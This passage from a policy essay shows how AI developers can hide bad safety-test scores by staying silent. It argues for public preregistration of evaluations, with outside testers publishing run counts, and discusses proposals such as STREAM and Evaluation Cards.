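If q is 0.75, t is 1/3, so a developer hides any score in the bottom third. Half of all developers stay silent, and half of those are hiding a score. If q is 0.96, t falls to 1/6, and four in five silent developers are hiding a score. Even at 0.99, t is 1/11, so a small doubt about whether a test took place lets developers hide a fair number of bad scores.

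It also harms honest developers. At q = 0.75, the assessor gives every silent developer a score of 1/3, although those hiding results deserve 1/6 on average and those with no results deserve 1/2. If Marlow hasn't tested Tern, it gets 1/3 instead of 1/2 and can't prove that it has no results to hide.

Readers of AI safety reports are often in the assessor's position. When they find no mention of CAISI's findings in the two system cards, for instance, they cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or the developers left its findings out. Readers of Chatbot Arena similarly see one score without knowing whether there were 26 others. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives an example from finance, in which a seller with a poor trading record pretends the record is shorter than it is.

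### Registering tests before they are run

If Marlow has to register a test publicly before running it, the assessor knows there should be a result. In the calculation, q rises to 1 and t falls to 0, so Marlow can no longer hide a bad score by staying silent. If the register is complete, registration also helps a developer with nothing to hide, because the lack of an entry shows that no test took place.

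An entry need not contain anything dangerous. Marlow could register "a test of whether version 3 of Tern helps with biological weapons, with one attempt per question, starting on 10 March", and say which result would make it delay the release. If Marlow later withheld the score, readers would know what was missing and could ask why. If even the subject of the test were sensitive, Marlow could file the entry with a government tester, or publish only a digital fingerprint of it and reveal the text later.

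Several recent proposals would bring registration into AI testing, though none has legal force:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to say which results would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered these interpretations in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.
- *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends compulsory registration for AI research. It found that AI journals and conferences did not require it, and acknowledged that registration can make projects longer and more stressful.
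- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks the people who build a test to publish their plan first, including how they will select and exclude tasks. This would make it harder for a test-maker to drop tasks on which a favoured model does badly.
- *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) wants journals and conferences to ask authors whether they registered a study, and reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tried.

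The number of configurations matters for the same reason as the number of variants on Chatbot Arena. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. If an AI tool had no effect, each study would have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive at the usual significance threshold. The chance of at least one false positive in three studies is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

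STREAM's condition for full credit seems weak because, read literally, it allows a developer to qualify by stating that it had not registered anything. Readers would then know to treat the conclusion more cautiously, but the developer could still decide what counts as a dangerous score after seeing the result.

Developers can evade a register more easily when tests are cheap to repeat. Marlow could run a test privately, see that Tern did well, register the test the next day and run it again. Drug companies can seldom afford to do this with a large trial. A register would also become useless if developers had to enter the thousands of small tests that engineers run while building a model. A more practical rule would cover only the tests that a developer cites in a system card or relies on for a release decision, and would require the developer to state how many times it had already run each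 one. If the developer lied about that number, an auditor or an employee could expose it.

Outside testers who run a test themselves don't need to trust the developer for this number. LMArena knows how many variants Meta entered, and a government tester knows how many versions of Tern it received and how often it ran each one. Either could publish the count alongside the score. For tests that developers run on their own computers, experience in medicine suggests that registration works best when someone with power over the outcome insists on it. After the medical journals' announcement, the registration rate rose by 73 per cent in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. AI developers don't need a journal's approval to release a model, so the pressure would have to come from regulators, large customers or the outside evaluators whose endorsement they want.
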